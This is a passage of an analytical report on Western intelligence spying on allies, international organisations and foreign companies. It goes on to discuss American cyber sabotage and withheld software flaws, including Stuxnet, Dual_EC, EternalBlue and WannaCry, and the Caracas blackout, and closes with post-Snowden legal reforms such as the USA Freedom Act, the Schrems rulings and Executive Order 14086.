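American spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny the story. Most of the diplomats seemed unconcerned. In CBS News' *Spy On The Wall Treatment A Given*, the Russian ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, called surveillance "a way of life", and his Bulgarian colleague joked that it would almost be an insult if nobody listened. Chile's deputy ambassador admitted that he was surprised. His reaction suggests that some targets were less used to spying than others, and that some of the governments whose votes Washington wanted had been speaking freely on the phone.

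Evidence of spying on the heads of international organisations is weaker. Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, claimed in 2004 that British spies had eavesdropped on Kofi Annan (Democracy Now!, *U.S. Found Spying on Head Of UN Atomic Watchdog*, 2004). She had served in the government she accused, which makes her a better witness than an anonymous official, but no public document supported her claim.

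In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. The administration thought him soft on Iran and wanted him replaced. According to the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*, officials were searching the transcripts for material to use against him. Dawn's *White House bugs IAEA chief's phone, says report* says three unnamed officials who had read the transcripts told the *Post* that they contained no sign of misconduct. JURIST's *US bugged UN nuclear chief's phones in ouster bid* (2004) reports that the NSA and the CIA neither confirmed nor denied the story. The claim rests on anonymous sources, though they had little obvious reason to invent an operation that had failed. If they were right, the United States was again eavesdropping on weapons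 inspectors, six years after the disclosures about UNSCOM.

In a 2009 cable, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, the State Department also asked its diplomatic missions to collect details about foreign diplomats at the UN, including mobile phone numbers, credit card numbers and frequent-flyer accounts. Hammond and Aldrich think the request was meant to support electronic surveillance, and report that retired American diplomats found it shocking.

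The NSA also targeted EU offices. NSA documents from September 2010, which *Der Spiegel* published in June 2013, describe access to phone calls, computer files and emails. According to DW's *NSA spied on EU* (2013), the targets were EU institutions in Washington and New York and the Brussels building where ministers of the member states meet. DW's *NSA 'spied on' French allies* (2013) reports that a document from June 2010 called the bugging of French diplomatic missions in Washington and New York a "success story". The NSA also got into the private network that French diplomats used to reach their ministry in Paris.

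Britain spied on its guests when it hosted the G20 group of major economies in 2009. The Guardian published documents showing this in June 2013. The Independent's *British spies at GCHQ 'spied on foreign politicians at G20 summit meetings'* reports that GCHQ targeted Turkey's finance minister and possibly 15 of his colleagues, and had broken into the network of South Africa's foreign ministry. Analysts tracked in real time which delegates were phoning one another. Silicon UK's *GCHQ Hacked G20 Politicians' Machines In 2009* reports that the NSA, working from its base in Yorkshire, tried to intercept the Russian president's calls and shared what it collected with the other four partners. A GCHQ briefing from August, *Turkey at the G20 pre-meeting in London September 2-5 2009*, shows that the agency wanted information on the views of Turkey, a NATO ally, on subjects including financial stability,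 global trade and economic recovery.

### Partners that opened their cables

Several European governments gave the NSA access to communications in their territory. The NSA calls such partners third parties. Their agreements generally did not forbid spying on each other, so each partner tried to protect its own citizens with written conditions and filters.

Germany's BND worked with the NSA on cables in Frankfurt from 2004 to 2008 and on satellite interception at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, from 2004 to 2013. The NSA supplied roughly 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers for Bad Aibling. A specialist blog post, *The NSA tried to spy on Danish and other European targets* (2020), explains how the BND screened them. Software first blocked addresses ending in .de and numbers with Germany's country code. It then checked the rest against a list of foreign numbers and addresses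 that Germans used, and finally looked for any connected to German interests, such as the arms makers EADS and Eurocopter. Anything that passed went into the collection system. The BND screened the results again before sending them to the NSA.

The BND's screening of NSA selectors mainly protected Germans. In 2015 Kurt Graulich, an independent investigator whom the German government appointed under political pressure, examined almost 40,000 selectors that the BND had rejected over ten years. He found that 62 per cent belonged to government agencies of EU member states and 7 per cent to EU institutions. Several hundred related to German targets, mostly companies, and some of those had been active for a time before being removed. Spying on other European governments did not break German law, but Graulich judged that the NSA had clearly violated its agreement with the BND, which allowed European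 targets only on a few specified topics. Later in 2015 reporters found that the BND had itself spied on France's foreign minister, the interior ministries of Austria, Poland and Denmark, the FBI and UNICEF.

Denmark's case came out later and is less certain, because journalists have described the key documents without publishing them. The Danish military intelligence service, FE, let the NSA use a search system called XKeyscore on traffic from Danish cables. The Record's *NSA spied on European politicians through Danish telecommunications hub* places the system at an FE base near Copenhagen. The agencies' agreement forbade the NSA to use it against Danish citizens and companies. But the Danish broadcaster DR reported that an internal FE analysis in 2012 found selectors, or search terms, for Denmark's foreign and finance ministries and for Terma, a defence company. Press accounts disagree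 about whether FE's filter blocked those selectors before they produced anything. If the filter worked as intended, few Danish messages got through.

Denmark's neighbours probably had no such filter. In 2014 FE began a secret inquiry, code-named Dunhammer, into what the NSA had been doing with the cables. DR and partner newsrooms in five countries reported its findings in May 2021. Cyprus Mail's *US spied on Merkel and other Europeans through Danish cables* (2021), relying on DR's account from nine unnamed sources, reports that the NSA spied on senior officials in Sweden, Norway, France and Germany from 2012 to 2014. They included Merkel; Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who served as foreign minister; and Peer Steinbrück, an opposition leader. Washington gave its assurance about Merkel's phone during this period, in October 2013, but the published findings do not show whether the NSA searched for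 her after that date.

According to DW's *Danish secret service helped US spy on Merkel* (2021), the Danish government knew by 2015 at the latest but only removed FE's leadership in 2020. The cooperation apparently continued after the inquiry. When the story broke, Denmark's defence ministry called the systematic bugging of close allies "unacceptable" without confirming that it had happened. DW's *Germany, France demand answers on US-Danish spying scandal* (2021) reports that Merkel and Emmanuel Macron asked Denmark and the United States to explain, and that Norway summoned an official from the American embassy. Norway's own intelligence service had passed surveillance of Russian politicians to the NSA, according to a leaked document cited in Statewatch's *NORWAY-USA*.

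Snowden had warned the European Parliament about this in March 2014. He described a "European bazaar" in which Denmark gave the NSA access on condition that it did not search for Danes, and Germany did the same for Germans. But the two countries' tapping points might lie on the same cable, so the NSA could search for Germans from the Danish one and Danes from the German one without breaking either agreement. The blog post argues that the evidence does not show mass surveillance of ordinary Europeans, because the known selectors named particular governments and firms. That is a fair correction on scale, but the Danish findings support Snowden's account of the method. The BND's filter would have blocked Merkel's number at Bad Aibling, but it did not apply to searches in Denmark.

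### Companies, and the claim about trade secrets

In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster TV Globo showed NSA training slides that named the network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, as a target. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, replied that the United States did not steal foreign companies' trade secrets for American firms or give those firms intelligence to increase their profits. He did not deny that the United States spied on foreign companies, and many documents show that it did.

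The agencies often broke into a company to reach its customers. GCHQ entered the servers of Stellar and Cetel, two German satellite communications providers, and compiled lists of their engineers and executives. It also targeted IABG, a German security contractor. The Intercept concluded that the ultimate targets were probably the companies' customers, who included governments in Africa and the Middle East that relied on Cetel for internet access. Christian Steffen, Stellar's chief executive, found his name on the list and told *Der Spiegel*, "I am shocked." GCHQ replied that all its work followed "a strict legal and policy framework".

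GCHQ infected the computers of engineers at Belgacom, Belgium's main telecommunications company, to gain access to equipment that handles calls from mobile phones abroad, according to documents that *Der Spiegel* published in September 2013. *The Intercept* reported in February 2015 that British and American spies had also stolen large numbers of encryption keys from Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards. Each card contains a secret key that encrypts the phone's radio link, and anyone with a copy can decode calls picked up from the air. Gemalto accepted that the intrusions had probably occurred in 2010 and 2011 but disputed that they had led to a large theft of keys.

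In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. The agency wanted to find out whether the company had ties to the Chinese army, and to learn how to exploit Huawei equipment in the countries that had bought it. At the time, the US government was warning that China could use the company's products for the same purpose.

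None of these cases contradicts Clapper. The agencies had security or intelligence reasons for wanting access to a telephone network, and the documents do not show anyone giving a stolen design to an American competitor. The Petrobras slides are more ambiguous because they do not show what the NSA took or why, and an oil company's plans could interest economists in Washington as well as rival bidders.

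While Denmark was choosing a replacement for its F-16s, the NSA apparently searched traffic on the Danish cables for information about two of the candidates, the Eurofighter and Sweden's Gripen, and for particular employees of Terma, which makes parts for the American F-35. Denmark chose the F-35. DR's sources suspected that the Americans wanted information about the purchase, though nobody has shown that they passed anything to Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer. Even without doing so, American officials could have used what they learned about Danish thinking or rival offers in their own talks with the Danish government, because the US government itself promotes the F-35 to its allies.

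Documents published in December 2013 show that the NSA and GCHQ also intercepted the communications of Joaquín Almunia, then the European Commissioner for economic and monetary affairs, in 2008 and 2009. Hammond and Aldrich connect this with the Commission's power to fine American companies such as Microsoft and Intel, but Almunia took charge of competition policy only in 2010. Knowing his views could still have helped American officials in economic talks with the EU, even if they passed nothing on to companies.

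Clapper's claim may therefore be true, but it rules out only theft on a company's behalf, not the use of intelligence in trade talks, arms sales or disputes with regulators. Outsiders also cannot check the claim, because the evidence would be in the records of who received each report. The European Parliament's ECHELON committee faced the same problem in 2001.

### The other defences

American officials also defended economic intelligence, arguing that they needed it to catch bribery and breaches of sanctions. Under Obama's directive of January 2014, spying to identify trade or sanctions violations did not count as seeking a commercial advantage. These aims are a plausible reason to monitor a bank that moves money for Iran, but they do not explain an interest in the Gripen or in Turkey's position on financial reform.

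Counterterrorism explains some programmes much better than others. The bulk collection of phone records had no other declared purpose, and Hammond and Aldrich show that resources after 2001 went mainly to terrorism and the wars. But Koza wrote that the surge in surveillance at the UN was because of a vote, and Alexander's affidavit listed both terrorism and foreign affairs as purposes of collection. The law did not require targets to be security threats, so the agencies did not need to claim that Merkel was one.

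When officials could not point to a threat, they defended the spying as normal practice. Caitlin Hayden told The Intercept that the United States gathered "foreign intelligence of the type gathered by all nations". Former intelligence officers dismissed the German complaints as insincere, and the BND's record gave them some justification. An IAEA spokesman likewise said, in The Week's *U.S. spied on IAEA*, that the agency had always assumed such spying took place. But most of the countries on the 2010 list could not spy on the United States in the same way. Guinea, for example, could not order Google to hand over an American diplomat's email, and it had no base like the one in Yorkshire from which to listen to a president's calls.

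## American sabotage operations and undisclosed software flaws, 2006 to 2026

While the NSA was collecting the messages of allied leaders, the United States was, by most accounts, sabotaging an Iranian nuclear plant with malicious code. Both the spying and the sabotage depended on weaknesses in commercial products. American agencies kept some software flaws secret, and the NSA appears to have had a weakness written into an official encryption standard. Hospitals, companies and governments around the world relied on the same products, and some were harmed when others obtained the secrets.

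### Stuxnet

The malicious code known as Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter isotope, which most reactors and many bombs need. Devices called frequency converters set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. Stuxnet reprogrammed the small industrial computers, made by the German company Siemens, that control these converters.

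The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet had to arrive on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), from the American security company Symantec, analyzed the code. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows and passed as legitimate software with digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. On each machine it looked for Siemens programming software, and then for a controller attached to converters from an Iranian or a Finnish maker that were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It left the equipment alone if it did not find such a setup.

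If Stuxnet found the equipment it was designed to attack, it waited and then changed the speed of the centrifuge motors. The converters at Natanz normally ran at about 1,064 hertz. Stuxnet raised this to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, near the rotors' limit, and then restored the normal speed. About 27 days later it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. Both changes strained the rotors, but the long gaps between them made the breakages look like ordinary mechanical failure, which was common in these centrifuges.

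Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems, explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) why the operators saw nothing unusual on their screens. The screens took their speed readings from the controller's memory. Stuxnet suspended the program that updated this memory, so the screens kept displaying the last normal value. An earlier version, in circulation by 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop.

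Estimates of the damage Stuxnet did depend on inspectors' counts of centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, calculated from IAEA reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Stuxnet's code handled machines in groups of 164, the size of the groups at Natanz, which supports a link between Stuxnet and the replacements. But these centrifuges often failed anyway, so nobody outside Iran can say how many of the thousand Stuxnet destroyed. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

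The length of the delay is even less certain. Unnamed American officials, who had reason to present the operation as a success, told David Sanger of the *New York Times* in 2012 that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka pointed out in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period, which suggests a much shorter delay, if any.

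Sanger's sources blamed the code's escape on a programming error, saying that a new version had spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz and from there to the internet. Symantec's evidence suggests a different route. Each copy kept a record of the machines it had passed through, and these records led back to five organisations in Iran, through which the attackers probably hoped to reach the plant. Stuxnet could have spread to the rest of the world from those organisations rather than from Natanz. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, discovered it while investigating an Iranian customer's computers that kept restarting. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60 per cent of them in Iran.

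The designers had taken care to limit the harm elsewhere. Stuxnet did not sabotage other industrial equipment, and it was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility. The code proves that its makers knew the layout of Natanz in detail, which narrows the list of suspects but does not establish who was responsible. Unnamed officials told Sanger that George W. Bush started the operation in 2006 and Barack Obama expanded it. An American prosecution gives their account some indirect support. In 2016 James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty to lying to FBI agents who were investigating the leak.

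Stuxnet may not have been the first American operation of this kind. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, sabotage code from 2005. It spread between computers and altered the results of high-precision calculation software, so an engineer could have based a design on wrong numbers (Paganini, 2026, *Fast16*). SentinelOne has not identified the exact software Fast16 was built to corrupt, but SecurityWeek lists three possible targets, including LS-DYNA, which Iran has reportedly used in nuclear weapons work. The case for American authorship rests partly on the code's appearance in a leak of NSA tools. If the attribution is right, the operation went undisclosed for about 21 years.

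### The Dual_EC random number generator

Encryption needs secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers make these keys from random numbers. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved several methods of generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC, was far slower than the others. Cryptographers soon found that its output was slightly less random than it should have been, and it also had a much more serious problem.

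Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number, s. In each round it computes sQ and publishes most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It then computes sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next s.

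The generator is insecure if whoever chose P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take the output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator held back, until one gives the right point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which reveals the next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator will produce, including the keys that protect a user's messages, while the output still looks random to anyone who doesn't know d.

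The standard gave values for P and Q but did not explain where they came from. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference in 2007 that the designer could have kept such a number, but they did not claim that anybody had. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a widely used software toolkit.

The Snowden files made the suspicion much stronger. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the Guardian and ProPublica reported that an NSA programme with a budget of about $250 million a year aimed, among other things, to weaken commercial encryption products and influence the standards behind them. The NSA had become "the sole editor" of the standard, according to an internal memo quoted by the *Times*. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC. It dropped the method from its draft guidance in April 2014 and completed the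 revised standard in June 2015. *Reuters* reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator in its products.

The number d has never become public, and no published document shows the NSA using it to decrypt a message. There is strong evidence that the agency wanted this kind of access and could create it, but weaker evidence that it used Dual_EC.

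In theory, Dual_EC came close to the ideal of "Nobody But Us", because a rival could not compute d even if it knew that d existed. But a rival could avoid that computation by replacing Q. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, had built Dual_EC into its firewalls with a Q of its own. In 2012 an intruder altered Juniper's code and replaced that Q with another, presumably one for which the intruder knew the matching number. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) showed that this change would have let the intruder decrypt traffic through the firewalls' private connections. Juniper, whose customers included American government agencies, discovered the change only in December 2015. *Bloomberg* reported in 2021 that the intruders belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government, but the American government has never publicly said who was responsible.

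### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do with the zero-days they find. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017. The review board has members from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the secretariat. If members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

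The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do with the flaw, how likely others are to find it, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. It also considers the harm to American companies and foreign relations if it came out that the government knew about the flaw. These are sensible criteria, but every member of the board belongs to the executive branch, so the process is not an outside check.

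In 2015 the NSA announced that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The rest, it said, were flaws that the makers had fixed before it told them or that it had kept secret for national security reasons. The figure suggests that disclosure was common, but it covered only products made or used in the United States. The NSA did not give the total number of flaws, so the number it withheld is unknown. The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious each flaw was, and a single flaw in Windows can matter more than hundreds in obscure programs. Nor did the agency say how long it waited before disclosing flaws, and one it reported after exploiting it for several years would still count towards the 91 per cent.

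Some flaws never reach the board because the rules exempt those covered by agreements with foreign partners or private sellers. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

Congress has since required some reporting. The first figure published under this requirement, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in February 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of those had come before the board in earlier years, so the government sometimes reconsiders a decision to keep a flaw secret. The published report did not give the number of flaws the government still held. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process in the Obama White House, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that it cannot continue as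 it is when AI is about to expose far more flaws.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The Windows flaw that the NSA reportedly kept secret for five years was in the software that shares files and printers over a network. The agency's tool for exploiting it, EternalBlue, sent a specially formed message to another computer and could then run code there without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that EternalBlue had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". They also said that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

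A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they obtained the tools. The NSA feared that EternalBlue was among the stolen files and warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

The NSA may already have lost exclusive control of some of this technology. Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, an espionage group that American prosecutors had linked to China, had used variants of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Buckeye's exploit differed from EternalBlue but used a related Windows flaw. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably copied the technique after observing an American intrusion, in which case using a secret tool can reveal it to others even if nobody steals the files.

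On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment in bitcoin, began spreading through EternalBlue. Each infected machine searched for others it could reach. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. That evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the code, which turned out to disable most new infections.

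WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, according to *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the British parliament. It infected 34 of these trusts, and the others had mostly shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to shared records. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The auditors estimated that the health service had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In five areas, some patients had to travel further for emergency treatment. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for restoring computers after the attack.

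Several parties share the blame. The United States, Britain and other governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea in 2017, and American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer the next year. The health service had also neglected its defences. Its central technology body had told trusts to install Microsoft's repair, but the auditors found that all the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported systems. The NSA's warning had given users almost two months to protect themselves. If the agency had reported the flaw when it began exploiting it, users would have had years, and routine updates would have repaired many of the machines that failed in 2017.

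The people harmed after EternalBlue was stolen had no part in the decision to keep the flaw secret. British intelligence received much of what the NSA collected, so Britain may have gained something from EternalBlue, but its patients and taxpayers suffered from a risk that their parliament had never been asked to accept. WannaCry also hit Spain's Telefónica, the French carmaker Renault and Russia's interior ministry, none of which could expect to benefit. In June 2017 Russian operators also used EternalBlue to spread NotPetya, an even more destructive attack that began in Ukraine. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the loss of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had to write the patches, including an emergency one for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier.

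Stuxnet did far less harm outside its target because its makers had restricted the complete weapon to one kind of plant. The oil company Chevron found it on its network in 2010 and reported no damage. EternalBlue, by contrast, was a general means of entry, and anyone who had it could attach their own program.

### The Caracas blackout

American officials still do not discuss Stuxnet, but by 2026 they were more open about using hackers to support military operations. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has acknowledged that Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, played a part in operations against Iranian nuclear facilities and in the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

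American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and parts of the city lost power during the raid. At a press conference afterwards, President Trump said that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise" the United States had. Caine told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been "layering different effects" to clear a path for the force. Cyber Command told Axios that it was "proud to support" the operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*). None of these statements attributes the blackout to a cyberattack.

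Unnamed officials were more specific, telling the *New York Times* that cyberattacks had cut the power and interfered with air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* reports that the hackers restored most of the electricity within minutes, but that districts near the base where the soldiers seized Maduro had none for up to three days.

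Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in conflicts, lists the exact locations of two damaged substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar. Videos and photographs reviewed for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* show apparent bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil, and damage at a third substation inside Fuerte Tiuna, a military base. Experts who saw the material told CyberScoop that the physical damage alone could explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a power-grid security company, saw no need for hacking if soldiers were going to fire on the substations anyway.

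Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from how long the outages lasted. Several affected substations had power again within two hours, and Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that this would not have happened if the Americans had bombed them. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer, told CyberScoop that power returned within minutes in very few places and that the other outages lasted a couple of hours. The site's experts considered this consistent with physical damage.

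The Venezuelan state power company's statement of 4 January, which Airwars reproduces, lists about forty neighbourhoods that still had no electricity that day, including Prado de María and Coche. The Panamericana substation supplies both, according to the energy ministry. The company had an interest in emphasising the damage, but its list fits the locations of the attacks and the *New York Times* report of long outages near the base. Gunfire or missiles therefore probably caused the longest outages. A cyberattack may have caused short ones elsewhere, though it is uncertain how much of the city lost power.

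Other explanations remain possible. Louise Marie Hurel mentions graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, in *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Michael Daniel told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped switches. Experts suggested to CyberScoop that hackers might have spent months mapping the grid so that pilots knew which substations to hit. That would be cyber espionage in support of an ordinary military strike.

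Later official statements confirm that hackers had a role in the raid, but not that they cut the power. In April Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that Cyber Command, which he heads, had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission. In military usage, "effects" implies disruption as well as spying, but he did not say what the effects were in his account of the raid. Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*, reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September that his agency's cyber operations had helped special forces locate Maduro. Ellis was describing espionage, and the report of his remarks contains nothing about the power supply.

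Venezuela would struggle to prove more. Its grid had already been failing for years when a blackout struck most of the country in 2019. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but according to RUSI, most experts blamed a fire that had destroyed transmission lines. In December 2025 the state oil company, PDVSA, accused the United States of a cyberattack that had reportedly halted deliveries. Independent researchers have not confirmed that claim either. To establish what happened on 3 January, investigators would need detailed records from the power company's control systems, which the company may never have kept.

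## What changed after the 2013 disclosures, and who gained protection

In August 2013, two months after the first stories from the Snowden files, Barack Obama asked a panel of five former officials and law professors to review American surveillance. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), made 46 recommendations. The best known was to stop the government from storing the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The panel also wanted surveillance of people abroad to serve national security alone, and senior officials to weigh the diplomatic harm before they approved spying on a foreign leader. It proposed giving foreigners the same rights over government records about them that Americans have under the Privacy Act of 1974.

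Congress wrote the main protection for Americans into law, while protections for foreigners came mostly from presidential orders, which a later president could withdraw. In 2016 Congress extended some Privacy Act rights to citizens of approved countries, but the rights covered records sent from those countries for law enforcement, not the NSA's intelligence files.

### Americans' phone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that Congress created to review counterterrorism programmes, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled, in a case that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought, that Congress had never authorised collection on this scale.

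The ACLU could bring that case only because of the leak. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. That June the Guardian published a secret order requiring a branch of the phone company Verizon to hand over the call records of all its customers, who included the ACLU.

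Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015. It left call records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get the surveillance court's approval to obtain those linked to a particular number or other search term. Bulk collection ended that November. The NSA still collected 534 million call records under the new system in 2017. The next year it deleted everything it had gathered under that system, because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The agency then abandoned the programme, and its legal authority expired in March 2020. Six months later, an appeals court in California found the original bulk collection unlawful but upheld the convictions of the four men who had appealed.

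These checks worked well for people who made calls in the United States but did much less for people abroad, whose call records the NSA could still collect overseas.

### Obama's directive on foreigners' data

Obama's directive of January 2014 was the main American reform for foreigners. It instructed the agencies to treat everyone with "dignity and respect", whatever their nationality. They could use material they collected in bulk for only six purposes: to counter espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American or allied forces, and international crime. They could keep a foreigner's personal information no longer than comparable information about an American, which usually meant five years.

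Few governments had ever set such limits on their spying abroad. But the six purposes restricted how the agencies used bulk data, not how much they gathered, and they did not apply to targeted surveillance, such as spying on a trade minister. A foreigner who suspected a breach could not go to court over it.

### Britain and the Strasbourg court

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled in February 2015 that GCHQ's access to data from PRISM and upstream collection had been unlawful until December 2014, because the government had kept the rules secret. The government had since disclosed enough of them to make the practice lawful. In June 2015 the tribunal ruled in favour of Amnesty International and a foreign organisation, the South African human rights group Legal Resources Centre, but only because GCHQ had broken its own procedures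 in handling their communications.

The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 kept the bulk powers that Snowden had exposed and set them out in public. A minister still issues each warrant, but a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, now has to approve it. Bulk interception must be aimed at the communications of people overseas. To pick out the messages of someone they know to be in Britain, analysts generally need a separate warrant for that person, but they do not need one for someone in Brussels or Nairobi.

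The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* on 25 May 2021 that Britain's previous surveillance system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. Ministers, rather than an independent body, had approved bulk warrants. Warrant applications had not described the kinds of search terms the agencies would use, and analysts had not needed prior approval to use search terms tied to a particular person. The 2016 act had already dealt with the first fault. The court allowed bulk interception if a state had safeguards at every stage, and it accepted Britain's rules for receiving intelligence from foreign partners.

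A less famous judgment, from September 2023, did more for foreigners. The Strasbourg court held that Britain owed Joshua Wieder, an American in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian in Berlin, the European Convention's privacy protection when it intercepted or searched their messages on British territory. The British tribunal had refused to hear their complaints because they lived abroad. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in May 2020 that the constitution bound the BND even when it spied on foreigners abroad, and parliament had to rewrite the law. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's homes in Mexico, and the amendment still gives foreigners abroad very little protection.

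### The Schrems rulings

The European Union had more power over American surveillance than Strasbourg did, because it could disrupt American business. EU law lets companies send personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. In 2000 the Commission accepted an arrangement called Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection authority in 2013 that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it through PRISM.

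The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. The Commission and the US government replaced it with Privacy Shield, which included an ombudsperson at the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that American surveillance practices had failed EU standards for both privacy and redress. In 2020 the judges found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not give orders to the intelligence agencies.

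More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield. They could use standard contracts instead, but only if those contracts protected the data in practice, which was hard to promise when an American agency could override them. In February 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, told investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its data transfers to the United States.

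The Court of Justice had no authority over the NSA and could not inspect its files. But it could bar companies that wanted European customers from exporting data, based on the published text of American law and what officials had acknowledged after the leaks. It did not need to prove that the agency had read any particular European's email, which secrecy usually makes difficult. Guinea or Chile could pass the same law, but American companies would lose far less by leaving those markets.

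The check was also slow and one-sided. Schrems waited more than two years for his first ruling and just over seven for the second, and most companies kept sending data in the meantime. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so the court had less power over French or German spying than over data exports to the United States.

### The 2022 order and its review court

President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to satisfy the Court of Justice, replacing most of Obama's directive. The order required signals intelligence to be necessary for and proportionate to one of twelve listed objectives, but let the president add objectives and keep the additions secret. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the safeguards cover personal information regardless of a person's nationality.

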